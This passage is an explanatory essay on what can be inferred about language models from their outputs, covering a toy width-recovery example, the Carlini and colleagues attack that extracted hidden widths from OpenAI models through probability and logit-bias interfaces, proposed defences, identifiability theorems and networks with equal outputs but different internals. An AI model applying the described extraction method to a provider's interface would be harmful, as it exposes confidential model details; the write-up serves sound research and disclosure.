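| car | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| tree | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| cup | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The outsider sees the scores but not the weights or hidden vectors. They can look for a mixture of the first two prompts, *x* times the first plus *y* times the second, that matches the third. The scores for "dog" and "cat" require

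*x* + 3*y* = 5

2*x* + *y* = 5

so *x* is 2 and *y* is 1. This mixture predicts scores of 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 for "car", 2 × 0 + 5 = 5 for "tree" and 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 for "cup", and all three are correct. If the model had a width of three, the predictions would generally fail. Here, every further prompt also gives a mixture of the first two, so the outsider can conclude that the scores have only two independent dimensions.

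Customers usually see probabilities instead of scores. The probabilities reveal only the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But each difference is also a fixed weighted sum of the hidden numbers, so the same reasoning applies.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Because of rounding errors, real scores are never exact mixtures, so the researchers measured how much the scores varied in each independent direction and looked for a sharp drop. They tested the method on six models whose widths were public. It was correct to within one for five of them, but gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768. They found that GPT-2 Small effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The method therefore gives a lower limit on the width, which equals the true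 width only if the model uses every dimension.

With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its commercial models. The interface showed the probabilities of only a few tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining these features, the researchers recovered enough scores to work out each model's width. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but agreed not to publish them. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

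OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive, so these results show what was possible in early 2024. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, such as adding noise or not letting customers use both features in the same request. A company could also fake a larger width by appending random numbers to the hidden vector, and the researchers showed how to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide this way. An outsider who did not know about the added numbers would get a precise but incorrect width.

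Even perfect scores do not reveal what the individual hidden numbers are. For any invertible matrix *G*,

*W***h** = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹**h**)

In the toy model, doubling every word's first weight and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave every score unchanged. Anderson's translation between picture-like and sentence-like formats relied on the same kind of cancellation. Knowing more about the model's design reduces this ambiguity. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that many models rescale their hidden vectors to lie on a sphere, and that outsiders who use this fact can recover the matrix up to a rotation or reflection.

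The number of dimensions can overstate how much information the hidden vector carries, a point made in the same paper. If the toy model's hidden vectors all lay on a circle, the five scores would still vary in two dimensions, but a single number, the angle around the circle, would determine them all.

### Two machines with the same outputs

Carlini and colleagues could recover the widths because they knew the scores came from a hidden vector and a fixed matrix. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine's internal states from its inputs and outputs alone. Two simple machines illustrate the difficulty he identified.

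Each machine is a sealed box with a button and a light. Machine A has two states and switches between them at every press. Machine B has four states and cycles through them.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on either machine | off | on | off | on | off |
| State of machine A | P | Q | P | Q | P |
| State of machine B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Machine B is in a different state after two presses than after four, but machine A is not. Nobody can discover this by pressing the button, because the two machines' lights always match. Someone who opened machine B could decode whether the number of presses was a multiple of four, but the machine never uses this information to control the light.

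An experimenter who knows nothing about the number of states cannot be sure what the light will do next. A third machine's light could alternate for 1,000 presses and then stay on forever. Knowing a limit on the number of states solves this problem. Suppose a machine has at most four states and its light alternates for four presses. The experimenter has seen the light five times, counting once before the first press, so the machine must have been in the same state at least twice. After the second time, it must repeat what it did after the first, so the light will alternate forever. In general, if a machine has at most *n* states, alternation over *n* presses is enough to show that its light will always alternate.

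The limit of four states determines how the machine will behave, but A and B both remain possible. A limit of two states would rule out B, and the experimenter would then know everything about the machine except the names of its states.

Limits of this kind are too large to help with a language model, because a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values. Knowing how the final layer works is far more useful.

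### When equal outputs fix a representation

Something is identifiable if the observable data fix it, apart from differences that no observation could reveal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked when a network's representations are identifiable from its output probabilities. They considered a broad family of models that includes ordinary language models and many image classifiers. If **f**(*x*) is the hidden vector for an input *x*, and **g**(*y*) contains the weights of a possible output *y*, then every model in the family computes

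*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(**f**(*x*) · **g**(*y*)) / [sum of the same expression over all outputs]

Earlier researchers had shown that if two such models of the same width give exactly the same probabilities, a linear transformation connects their hidden vectors. The main step is to compare each output with a reference output *y*₀, which removes the sum:

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*) = **f**(*x*) · [**g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*₀)]

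If the second model, with **f**′ and **g**′, gives the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must also match. Choose *d* outputs, and let *L* and *L*′ be the matrices whose columns are the differences in brackets for the two models. Then

*L*ᵀ**f**(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ**f**′(*x*)

and, if *L* has an inverse,

**f**(*x*) = *A***f**′(*x*), where *A* = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*′ᵀ

The same matrix *A* works for every input. The two models may therefore represent the same content with different numbers, but they must arrange the contents in the same way, apart from stretching, rotating and similar changes.

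The result has two conditions. First, the probabilities must be equal for every input and every output, including very unlikely ones. Second, the models must satisfy what Nielsen and colleagues call diversity, which means that the hidden vectors, measured from a reference input, vary in all *d* dimensions, and so do the outputs' weights, measured from a reference output. The five-word toy model satisfies diversity. Nielsen and colleagues expect language models to satisfy it easily because these models have many more tokens than dimensions. But if GPT-2 Small effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions, it does not quite satisfy it.

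### Nearly equal probabilities

In practice, two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Researchers often measure how far apart the probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between the models' log probabilities, weighted by the first model's probability for each output. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different representations.

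Suppose two classifiers look at the same picture of a dog:

| | dog | cat | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 99.8% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| Second model | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.19% |

The KL divergence is only about 0.005, because the models differ only on unlikely answers. But the first model assigns "cat" 19 times the probability of "truck", and the second does the reverse. If both models became more confident and the two small probabilities shrank by a factor of 100, the divergence would shrink by the same factor, but the ratios would stay the same. The hidden vectors depend on those ratios. Over many pictures, such differences can leave the classes arranged so differently that no linear transformation relates the two models' representations.

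In one simulation, Nielsen and colleagues reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 in this way. After the best linear match, the correlation between the two models' hidden vectors never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues then defined another distance, which compares how log probabilities vary across inputs and outputs and does not give less weight to unlikely outputs. If this distance is at most *ε*, and the models meet some further conditions, the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2*dε*, where *d* is the width of the representations. A dissimilarity of 0 is a perfect match and values close to 1 mean almost no match, so the limit is useful only when *ε* is below 1/(2*d*). This is 0.25 for a width of 2, but about 0.00024 for a width of 2,048. They acknowledge that the limit is looser than it needs to be. In the simulation, the new distance stayed at about 1.32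 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero, so the new distance correctly indicated that the models were not close.

They also trained the same type of image classifier more than once on photographs in ten categories. Two performed about equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. Similar performance therefore does not guarantee similar representations. However, the KL divergence between these two classifiers was more than 1, so their probabilities were not nearly identical. In another experiment, wider networks tended to have both closer probabilities and more similar representations. Large models may therefore be more alike than the theorem requires.

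Commercial interfaces that show only the most likely tokens also hide the small probabilities that matter here. The results cover only the final hidden vector and the output weights. Even someone who knew every probability could not tell from them whether a model had reached "Austin" by way of Texas. Anthropic's researchers established this by tracing and changing a model's activations.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

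Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ in their earlier layers. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and computes the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every input. Plotting a unit's activation at every position also gives a picture of what that unit does.

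The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The program made each new set by slightly changing the networks behind the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues gave random weights to a network with the same layers and trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull. The two pictures looked the same.

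The Picbreeder network represented the left-right symmetry of the skull in its early layers and used it to draw both sides. Different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had no such symmetry until its final layer, and its units showed an irregular mix of patterns.

The researchers then changed individual weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The researchers chose the printed examples, which they say fairly represent most of the weights, and also published the complete set. In case the trained network's order was spread across many weights, they also changed both networks along random directions, and found the same contrast.

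This does not contradict the theorem about equal probabilities, because these networks compute colours, not probabilities, and the difference is in their earlier layers. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes more generally how two representations can be equivalent for an observer and still respond differently to an intervention. Kumar and colleagues could intervene because they had the weights, but customers of a commercial model can change only the prompt.

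Kumar and colleagues think that large language models may be disorganised in a similar way, and that unusual prompts can sometimes reveal it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 in all three trials with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. The researchers take this as a sign that the model added objects and animals in different ways, although six answers from one old model are weak evidence. They expect such mistakes to become rarer in larger models whether or not the internal organisation improves.
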